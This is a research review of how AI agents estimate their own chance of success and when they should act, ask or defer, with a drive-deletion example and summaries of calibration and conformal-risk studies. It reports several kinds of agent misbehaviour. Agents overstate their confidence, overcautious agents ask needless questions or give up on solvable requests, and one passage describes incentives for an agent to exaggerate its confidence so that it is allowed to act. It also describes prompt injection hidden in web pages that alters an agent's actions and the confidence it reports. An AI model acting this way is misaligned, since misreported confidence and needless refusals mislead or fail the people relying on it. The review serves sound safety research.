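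*AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict their own scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. Their predictions were often about 80% and had little relation to their true scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its score, and on several runs it predicted a score in the mid-90s when it had scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 underestimated its score most of the time, typically by more than 10 points, but on one very hard task it and GPT-5.6 Sol both predicted about 70% when their true scores were 7% and 14.5%, respectively. The two newer models gave their estimates in a separate turn, while the older ones gave theirs in the same turn, so some of the difference between older and newer models may be due to the method.

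Whether it is better to overstate or understate probabilities depends on the payoffs. An agent that understates every probability by 10 points gives 89.9% for a drive that is 99.9% likely to be abandoned, and checks the log unnecessarily, which loses 0.8. An agent that overstates by 10 points deletes a drive that is only 90% likely to be abandoned, and loses 17.7 compared with checking. For the password that may have leaked, understating is more dangerous. An agent that gives 4% when the chance of a leak is 14% leaves the password active and forgoes 18 on average.

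Agents can also be overconfident before they start a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read the description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of solving it. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5 9B overestimated by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

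*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on much harder problems, 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model solved nine of them, but it had put its chance of success at 62% on average and never below 50%. Measured by squared error, its probabilities were worse than saying 50% every time. They were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 71%. Six of the nine conjectures it solved were among the 26 to which it had given a chance of 70% or more. A mathematician with limited computing time could sensibly start with those 26, but should not plan on proving most of them.

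Models seem to do better on single decisions than on long tasks. *System1-Arena* (2026) compared 29 models on decisions without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest accuracy, 81%, and the lowest Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities. But in four open models, reasoning for longer improved accuracy without reliably improving calibration. So a company can't assume that an agent that reasons for longer will also better estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

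### Better information, better checks and training

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied what changes an agent's overconfidence when the task stays the same. Their agents had to find and run specialist scientific models, for example to use images to estimate how far away galaxies are. Some agents also had to predict their own score. The researchers divided the prediction error by the gap between the language model's score alone and the specialist model's score. This ratio measures errors in predicted scores, so a small average error doesn't show that an agent's probabilities are calibrated.

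The agents' predictions were too high on average, and letting them reason made almost no difference. The smallest of the three main models was more overconfident than the two larger ones. A full recipe for the task helped most. Agents that had one made much smaller errors than agents that had to work out the method, partly because the recipe made the result predictable. On the galaxy task, every completed run with the recipe reproduced the specialist's score.

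The researchers also told agents not to submit an answer unless their own checks convinced them, but this barely changed what the agents did. The share that compared their work with known answers rose from 19% to 22%, and about three quarters checked only the format. Giving agents a tool that scored their work had a much larger effect. The average overestimate fell from 9.3% of the gap to 0.2% for one model and from 7.3% to 2.6% for another. These figures are a best case because the tool used the correct answers, which a working agent wouldn't have. For the drive, this suggests that giving the agent access to the log would help more than telling it to be sure.

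Claude Sonnet 5 came close even without such a tool, underestimating by 1.6% of the gap on the three tasks where the specialist was stronger. A comparable Qwen model overestimated by 9.2%. Sonnet 5 assessed itself more accurately, but its average result was slightly lower.

Training can also help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model attempt each task several times and state, at every step, its chance of eventually succeeding. Each statement earned a reward of

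1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest estimate earns the most on average. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, saying 30% earns 0.79 and saying 90% earns 0.43. Training with this reward and some variations on it cut the calibration error on simulated household tasks from 42 points to less than 12, and the agent solved as many tasks as before.

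The improvement came mostly from recognising hard tasks. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could decide at the start whether to take on a task or hand it over. It would be less useful for deciding when to stop an attempt that had begun to go wrong. The larger models' doubts were also uninformative for that decision.

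### Different thresholds in different models

Better probabilities don't help an agent that compares them with the wrong threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the implicit thresholds of eight models by giving them accuracy figures. The models predicted whether a loan would be approved, whether a comment was toxic, whether a hotel guest would cancel, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

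A model with a higher implicit threshold defers more, and Chow's rule turns each threshold into a ratio of costs:

| Model | Implicit threshold | How many times worse than deferring an error would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
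| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No ratio is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio is high enough |

The prompt gave no costs, so none of the thresholds below 100% is wrong in itself, but a company can't see which threshold its agent uses. If it replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, its agent would go from treating an error as 11 times as bad as a question to treating it as twice as bad, with the same instructions. The company couldn't infer the threshold from a model's size either, because the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

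When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, models overestimated themselves in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Four models were overconfident in at least three quarters of their combinations, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most of theirs.

A model can be overconfident yet cautious, as Mixtral 8x7B was, and correcting only one of these faults may make its decisions worse. Suppose an agent should act when it is at least 80% likely to be right, but it overestimates that probability by 15 points and requires 95% before acting. The two errors cancel out, so it defers exactly when it should. If someone corrects its probabilities but leaves the threshold at 95%, it will start deferring cases that it gets right 90% of the time. A company that buys a better-calibrated version of the agent could therefore get more needless questions.

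### Telling a model the costs

The obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad an error is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as deferring, which makes the best threshold 75%. They then counted how often two of the models made the right choice between going ahead and deferring:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
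| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

The figures without stated costs are a weak baseline, because a model can't aim for a 75% threshold without being given the costs. The second and fourth rows give a fairer comparison, and they show that both models used the stated costs much better when they could reason about them. Without the costs, reasoning improved Qwen's predictions but also made it defer less, so its choices were no better. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, but the improvements are large.

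Fine-tuning did better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by how many times worse an error is than deferring, and defer if the result is above 1. For example, if the accuracy is 91% and an error is 4 times worse than deferring, the result is 9% times 4, or 0.36, so the model should go ahead. After training on three kinds of decision, it made the right choice nearly every time on all four, including the film decisions it had not trained on. This held when an error was anywhere from 2 to 50 times worse than deferring.

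But the prompt gave the model its accuracy, which a real agent has to estimate for itself. When the researchers left that number out, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. It still made the right choice about 84% of the time, because the exact accuracy matters little when the stakes are extreme. If an error is 50 times as bad as deferring, the threshold is 98%, so an agent that estimates its accuracy at anywhere from 75% to 85% will defer. If an error is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 75%, at the bottom of the invented range, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training corrected the model's threshold but didn't improve its knowledge of its own accuracy.

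### Questions and approvals in everyday use

Overcaution is harder to measure than overconfidence because a needless question doesn't make a task fail. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. An agent that was less sure of harder tasks would behave this way, whether or not all its questions were necessary.

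The interruptions are some evidence of questions that Claude Code failed to ask. Users stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct something in 32% of cases, and because Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's classification of the sessions. Less human involvement did not lead to worse results, at least in that period.

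Many requests for approval come from the product's settings rather than from the model's uncertainty. Claude Code used to ask before each action unless users changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans. Asking about a plan therefore changes what the agent does far more often than asking about a single action.

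A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were fine, or that users weren't reading them. To find out, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one approval prompt per session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence about people approving an agent's actions, unlike the results for radiologists and image labellers. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product.

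An approval prompt is worth much less when users often miss dangerous commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and each approval inconveniences the user by 0.1 on the same scale as harm. If users always catch the dangerous command, asking is worthwhile when the harm is above 100. If they catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, the harm has to be above 735, and if they catch 5%, above 2,000.

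Needless prompts also lead people to switch off the useful ones. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had ever turned permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Since August 2026, a classifier has reviewed commands by default on several plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. To judge whether it is overcautious, a company would also need to know how many safe commands it blocks.

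Coding agents can also ask too few or too many questions. *CONTRA* (2026) compares several ways of deciding when a coding agent should ask about unclear requirements. Methods that let the model decide often miss necessary questions. A method that generates several programs and asks wherever they behave differently asks many unnecessary ones. The paper's own method filters the possible questions before asking any, and it achieved a better balance between missed and unnecessary questions with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

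An agent can also hand over work that it would do better itself. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 152 astronomy questions and access to an older specialist model. The specialist got 67% right, while the strongest language model alone would have got 97%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. Nearly all used it even when the instructions didn't mention it. They may have taken the specialist's presence as a hint to use it, but if an agent should defer only to somebody more likely to be right, they should have answered the questions themselves.

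### Stopping for the wrong reason

An agent that rightly holds back still has to choose what to do instead. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) tests this choice with 32 requests in eight groups of four. In one group, the agent has a table of gross and net revenue for three quarters. It can answer a question about net revenue in the second quarter. If the user asks only for "revenue" in that quarter, it should ask which kind. If the user wants a cell changed and the agent can't edit the spreadsheet, it should request access. If the user wants a figure for the fourth quarter based only on the table, it should say that it can't answer.

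Unlu gave one unnamed frontier model four different prompts. The table shows its responses to the 24 requests that it could not complete as they stood:

| Prompt | Went ahead anyway | Stopped for the wrong reason | Responded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Choose one of the four responses | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Choose one, and state confidence from 0 to 100 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
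| Choose one after a checklist of what is missing | 2 | 0 | 22 |

When asked for a confidence figure, the model never acted prematurely, but it tended to give up on requests that could have been resolved by asking a question or getting access. Unlu concludes that agents need a list of possible responses more than they need a confidence score. But the list can't be the whole explanation, because the model had the same list when asked for a confidence figure and did worse than when it wasn't asked for one. With every prompt, the model avoided refusing any of the eight requests it could already complete.

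This evidence is weak because the test covers only 32 requests and one model. The correct answers were also in the same session as the model's responses, so Unlu treats the results with structured prompts as an upper limit. But the problem the test points to does not depend on those numbers. An agent can be 60% sure that a drive is abandoned in each of three situations and still need to act differently in each. If it lacks permission to read the log, it should request access. If it does not know whether the owner counts a yearly audit as use, it should ask the owner. If the owner left years ago without a record, it should leave the drive alone.

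## How to set a threshold for a working agent

A company that wants an agent to delete its abandoned drives and keep the live ones has to turn the theory into settings. It can do this in six steps:

1. Group the agent's actions by how easily somebody can undo them and how much they affect.
2. Estimate B and H for each group, or ask the people affected how many right actions would make up for one wrong one.
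3. Calculate the thresholds, and see how far they move if the estimates are wrong.
4. Measure how accurate the agent's probabilities are near those thresholds.
5. Decide where to put the rule: in the agent's instructions, in its training or in separate software.
6. Record what happens, and revise the estimates.

### Grouping the actions

The examples used so far fall into four groups:

| Group | Example | B | H | Action threshold |
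|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, small reach | Label a drive "possibly unused" | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Reversible for two days | Delete a drive when the provider holds deletions | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Permanent, one drive | Delete a drive for good | 10 | 190 | 95% |
| Permanent, many drives | Delete 100 drives on one assumption about the log | 1,000 | 69,000 | 98.6% |

Calculating the threshold for the mildest and the worst action in a group shows whether the group is too broad. For permanent deletions, the thresholds are 50% for a drive that holds a restorable copy and 97.4% for one that holds live data, so an agent that can tell the two apart needs a separate group for each. Actions the agent has no authority to take don't belong in any group, because a high probability doesn't give the agent that authority.

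### Asking people about the costs

Health researchers often measure how bad an outcome is by asking people what gamble they would take, or how many years of life they would give up, to avoid it. Tsalatsanis and colleagues object that these methods take a long time and can give biased answers. Rating scales are easier, but a single scale doesn't capture trade-offs, so the team asks for two regret ratings.

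Asking for an exchange rate is quicker. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, which means that missing the cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A drive owner could answer a similar question, "In how many deletions would you accept one mistake?" An answer of 20 gives a threshold of 95%.

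The company should also ask for the amounts separately, because the two methods may give different results. Suppose the owner accepts one mistake in 1,000 deletions but values the lost work at $1,900 and the saved fees at $100. Accepting only one mistake in 1,000 to save $100 implies that a mistake does $99,900 of harm. Either the $1,900 leaves something out, such as records that the law protects, or the owner chose "one in 1,000" just because it sounded careful. The hospital doctors' answers to two versions of a question hardly correlated, which is a reason not to rely on only one method.

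### When the harm is wrong by a factor of ten

If the estimate of H is ten times too low, the odds that the agent requires are also ten times too low. The table shows the effect on the drive, with and without the access log:

| Harm of deleting a live drive | Action threshold without the log | Range in which checking the log is best |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 65.5% | 8.9% to 94.8% |
| 190 | 95% | 32% to 99.5% |
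| 1,900 | 99.5% | 81% to 99.95% |

If the agent can check the log, it should do so for every drive between 81% and 94.8%, whichever estimate of the harm is right. People whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 can therefore agree on what the agent should do at 92%. If there were no log, the choice for any drive between 65.5% and 99.5% would depend on which estimate is right.

Where the estimate does matter, underestimating the harm usually does more damage than overestimating it. Suppose an agent without the log uses the 95% threshold. If the true harm is 1,900, deleting a drive that is 97% likely to be abandoned loses 47 on average. If the true harm is 19, keeping a drive that is 90% likely to be abandoned forgoes an average gain of only 7. A company that considers all three estimates equally likely should use their average, 703, because the middle estimate, 190, would make the agent delete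 too readily. The average gives a threshold of 98.6%.

### Comparing policies with a decision curve

Sometimes people can't agree on the costs at all. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for this situation in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It needs only a set of past cases with the model's predictions and the true outcomes, and it compares policies over a whole range of thresholds. For a threshold t and n cases, the formula is:

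net benefit = (right actions / n) − (wrong actions / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor, t / (1 − t), equals H/B, the number of right actions needed to make up for one wrong one. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate. A wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars has to convert one currency to the other before working out the profit. Net benefit likewise converts wrong actions into an equivalent number of right ones.

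Suppose an agent has rated 100 drives and the company has found out which of them were abandoned:

| Stated probability | Drives | Abandoned | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 97% | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 92% | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 85% | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With a threshold of 95%, the agent deletes 60 drives, 59 of them correctly. The net benefit is 0.59 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.40, which is as good as deleting 40 abandoned drives and making no mistakes. Since B is 10, that is a gain of 400. Deleting all 100 drives has a net benefit of 0.90 − 0.10 × 19 = −1.00, a loss of 1,000. Repeating the calculation at other thresholds gives the decision curve, here as a table:

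| Threshold | Always delete | Never delete | Delete above the threshold | Check the log for every drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 95% | −1.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 99% | −9.00 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

In every row, deleting only above the threshold is at least as good as always deleting or never deleting. The last column uses the log's average error rates and subtracts 0.05 (a twentieth of B) for the check. Checking the log is clearly the best policy from 80% to 99%, so people whose thresholds differ within that range don't need to agree on one.

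Doctors can use the method the same way. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) applied it to 740 men with a raised level of a prostate cancer marker, about a quarter of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everybody at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying nobody at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers judged that most men's thresholds lay between 10% and 40%, so the model was useful to nearly all the men.

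A decision curve from a small sample can be misleading, especially at high thresholds. If one more of the 60 deleted drives had been in use, the net benefit at 95% would have halved to 0.20. The curve will also look too good if the company draws it from the cases it used to build or correct the agent's probabilities. In Vickers and colleagues' simulations with 77 men, 20 of whom had cancer, testing a model on the data used to build it overstated its net benefit by 11% at a threshold of 25% and by 19% at 60%. The company should set some cases aside and draw the curve from those.

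### Measuring the probabilities where they matter

An agent that can check the log needs accurate probabilities mainly around 32% and 99.5%, where its best choice changes. Errors do more harm near the upper threshold. An agent that wrongly skips the log loses about 1.9 for each percentage point by which the true probability is below 99.5%, while one that wrongly checks it loses only about 0.13 for each point below 32%. The upper threshold is also harder to test, because showing that an agent is reliable there takes about 600 cases without an error.

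The company should also compare the agent's stated confidence with its success rate at the stage of the task when it acts. For an agent that deletes things at the end of a task, that means testing it at the end. The question-answering agent that Lin and colleagues tested was underconfident at its first step, stating a 49% chance of success when 66% of runs succeeded. At the sixth step it was overconfident, stating 45% when only 13% of the 15 runs that got that far succeeded.

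### Ways to give an agent the rule

| Where the rule goes | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Costs in the prompt | Estimates of B and H | The model still has to estimate its own probability |
| Costs and corrected probabilities in the prompt | Past cases with known outcomes | A confidently wrong probability misleads the agent |
| Training | Access to the model and many examples | The company has to repeat it for each new model |
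| Separate software | A risk score and the power to block actions | It may know less about the task than the agent does |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to compare costs correctly, but it still made up a figure for its own accuracy when nobody supplied one. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) supply that figure by estimating the relevant probabilities separately and putting them in the prompt with the costs. The model then reasons about what to do. They tested this on three tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

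The simplest task is a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The model can guess at once or look inside a box first, but each look reduces the eventual reward. In one game, the boxes had chances of 4%, 68% and 28%, and each look cut the reward to a fifth of its previous value. Guessing the second box immediately would have earned 0.68 on average. With its reasoning switched off, the model looked in the first box, then the second, and correctly guessed the third, for a reward of 0.04.

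In the second task, the model answered 1,000 factual questions from PopQA, either from memory or after looking up documents. Looking up documents again reduced the reward. The researchers asked the model how confident it was and corrected its stated confidence with isotonic regression, which cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. In the third task, the model wrote code to read a data file of unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code to see whether it worked. A tiny separate model predicted the format from the file's name.

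The table shows the average reward for each method:

| Method | Boxes | Questions | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no reasoning | 0.441 | 0.244 | – |
| Prompt, with reasoning | 0.476 | 0.283 | 0.229 |
| Prompt with probabilities, with reasoning | 0.625 | 0.293 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | – | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with probabilities | – | – | 0.268 |

The box game has the clearest result. The model followed the best possible strategy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and was allowed to reason, but in only 20% when it had the probabilities and wasn't allowed to reason. Without the probabilities it did so in 23%, which is a poor measure of its reasoning because a model can't be expected to find the best strategy without them.

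On the questions, the gain over ordinary prompting was only 0.01, which could be chance. The large fall in calibration error doesn't by itself show that the model got better at telling which questions it could answer. It could answer 23% of them from memory, so saying "23%" every time would have given it almost no calibration error. A rule that used only the average accuracy with and without documents, and looked things up when that was worth the discount, would have earned about 0.26. Both prompted versions that reasoned did better than that, so they must have had some ability to distinguish the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Most of that ability was present before the correction.

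On the file tasks, reinforcement learning (training the model by rewarding good results) taught the model to always run a test before running its code, whatever the penalty for each. The model trained with probabilities sometimes ran its code first when the penalty for doing so was small. It scored significantly higher than the other trained model in the two settings where that penalty was smallest, and about the same in the other two.

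An agent can do worse with bad probabilities than with none. When Ding and colleagues scrambled 40% of the format predictions, the reward fell to 0.251, slightly below reinforcement learning without probabilities. When they made the predictions 95% confident in wrong formats, it fell to 0.203, below even the untrained model without predictions. In all three tasks, a wrong answer earns nothing but does no further damage, so the method hasn't been tested where H is much larger than B, as it is for the drive.

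### Conformal risk control

A company may also want a limit on harm that doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities being right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit. For deletions, the company collects n past drives and counts how many live ones the agent would have deleted at each threshold. It then uses the lowest threshold for which

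(live drives deleted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next drive is a mistake. If the limit is 1% and the company has 499 past drives, a threshold can wrongly delete up to four of them and still meet the limit. With fewer than 99 past drives, no threshold can meet it, and the agent should delete nothing. The guarantee holds even if the agent's scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores will make the agent delete fewer drives.

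The method works well when its assumptions hold. In a test on finding growths in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that the program missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.9% on average.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the past cases and the new one, so a company with an unlucky sample may exceed the limit for as long as it uses that threshold. The guarantee is also an average over all drives, including those the agent leaves alone. If the agent deletes one drive in ten, a 1% limit allows 10% of its deletions to be wrong, twice the 5% at which deleting is no longer worthwhile. Keeping wrong deletions to 5% would require a limit of 0.5%. The method also doesn't use B, so it can cap the harm but can't replace the action threshold.

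The method assumes that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. The share of deletions that are wrong may seem a more natural loss to control, but it violates this assumption. Raising the threshold can increase that share if it mostly stops correct deletions, even though it can't increase the number of live drives deleted. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses like this, provided that small changes in the past cases don't change the chosen threshold too much.

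### Why long tasks break the guarantee

The other assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. Separate drives from one company may roughly satisfy it, but the steps of one task do not, because each action changes what the agent faces next. Lin and colleagues point out that applying the method separately at each step therefore guarantees nothing about the whole task. Even if a 1% limit held at each of 20 steps, up to 20% of tasks could include a harmful step.

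One solution is to count each complete task as a single case, as *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does for agents that use tools and look up documents. This requires many more runs, since a 1% limit needs at least 99 complete tasks with known results. Farzaneh and Simeone also calibrate on whole tasks, but their fallback would be dangerous for deletions. If no combination of thresholds passes their tests, the small model handles every step and never defers, which meets the limit on deferrals but not the minimum success rate. An agent that deletes drives should instead leave them alone when no thresholds pass.

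Changing the agent also breaks exchangeability. Suppose the past cases come from an agent that deleted only drives unused for a year, and the company wants one that deletes after three months. The old record contains little evidence about drives that only the new agent would delete. Prinster and colleagues therefore limit how much more likely the new agent can be than the old one to take any action. They reweight the old agent's record to estimate the new agent's harm, start from the strictest limit, and relax it only while the estimated harm stays within the company's tolerance. Picking the loosest limit that looks safe would tend to select one whose harm was underestimated by chance. The method requires knowing how likely each agent is to take each action, and assumes that the world hasn't changed.

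### A safeguard outside a phone agent

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, put conformal risk control outside an agent that operates a phone. Before each tap or swipe, a separate model scores the risk of that action. If the score is above the calibrated threshold, another model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent think again, or stop. The researchers tested it on 150 tasks that invite harm, such as sending a payment to the wrong person, and compared it with the phone agent AutoGLM:

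| Method | Harm rate | Tasks handled correctly | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM, no safeguard | 3.6% | 44% | 1.6% |
| AutoGLM, told to check itself | 4.3% | 45% | 3.9% |
| AutoGLM with hand-written rules | 24.4% | 47% | 46.2% |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.3% | 46% | 3.9% |
| CORA | 4.4% | 80% | 19.2% |

CORA handled far more tasks correctly, but its harm rate was no lower than that of AutoGLM with no safeguard. On 150 harmless tasks, it intervened needlessly only 0.4% of the time. On an older benchmark of risky phone use, it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones, which would soon tire a reviewer. The 150 harmful tasks came from a different source than the cases used for calibration, so the formal guarantee does not cover them.

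Under a 1% limit, more than 1% of the actions that CORA allows without a person can be harmful. Feng and colleagues say the limit caps the harmful share of these actions at 1%, but their formula also includes the actions CORA blocks in the total.

### Who applies the rule

An agent that applies its own threshold can use everything it knows about the task and doesn't have to wait for another program. But if high confidence lets it act, training may teach it to report high confidence. Suppose an agent must be 95% sure to act and is really 80% sure. Under the squared-error reward that Hathidara used, saying 80% earns 0.84 on average and saying 95% earns 0.82. If the agent also gets more than about 0.02 for being allowed to finish the task, it earns more by exaggerating. A reward for honest probabilities therefore protects against this only if the agent loses more by exaggerating than it gains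 by acting.

Other people can exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions in a document or web page. Lin and colleagues warn that these instructions can change both what an agent does and the confidence it reports. Asking the agent several times may not help, because the hidden text can affect every answer. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating confidence from the model's internal activity rather than from what it writes.

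Moving the comparison into separate software doesn't solve either problem if the software uses the agent's own stated probability. CORA avoids this by training a separate model to score the risk. It also fixes the user's goal at the start and treats text on the screen as evidence rather than instructions. When the researchers removed this protection, they needed a much more cautious threshold to stay within the same limit. A company that has to rely on stated confidence can at least ask for it in a separate session, without mentioning the threshold, and keep it out of the training reward. These steps remove an incentive to exaggerate, but not ordinary overconfidence, which Kaddour and colleagues also found in separate runs.

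Software that enforces rules from outside the agent may lack information about what the agent did earlier in the task. Rules about kinds of action are more dependable than rules about confidence, because the software can recognise a permanent deletion without input from the agent. The agent can sensibly apply its own thresholds to reversible actions, while separate software holds permanent ones for a check or a person's approval. If an agent's work resembles the traffic that Anthropic sampled, about one action in 125 is irreversible, so the software would seldom interrupt.

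### Monitoring and revising

For each decision, the company should record the stated probability, the threshold, what the agent did and the outcome. Since people seldom complain that the agent was too cautious, the company should also ask owners about a random sample of the drives it kept. Auditing a random sample of deletions before they become permanent catches mistakes that nobody would otherwise report.

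The company can also use the record to check whether the agent's probabilities are right. If the agent deletes 1,000 drives that it rates 99.6% likely to be abandoned, about four should turn out to be in use. If its probabilities are right and its errors are independent, the chance of nine or more is only about 2%. If the count reaches nine, the company should stop the unchecked deletions and have the agent check the log again.

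A single bad deletion is a poor reason to raise the threshold, because even a correctly set threshold allows some bad deletions. The company should check whether the loss was larger than its estimate of H, or whether the agent is wrong more often than its stated probabilities imply. It should recalculate the thresholds when the costs change, and measure the probabilities again when it changes the model or the kind of work. After any correction, it should redraw the decision curve using new cases, because the old error may have been offsetting another one.
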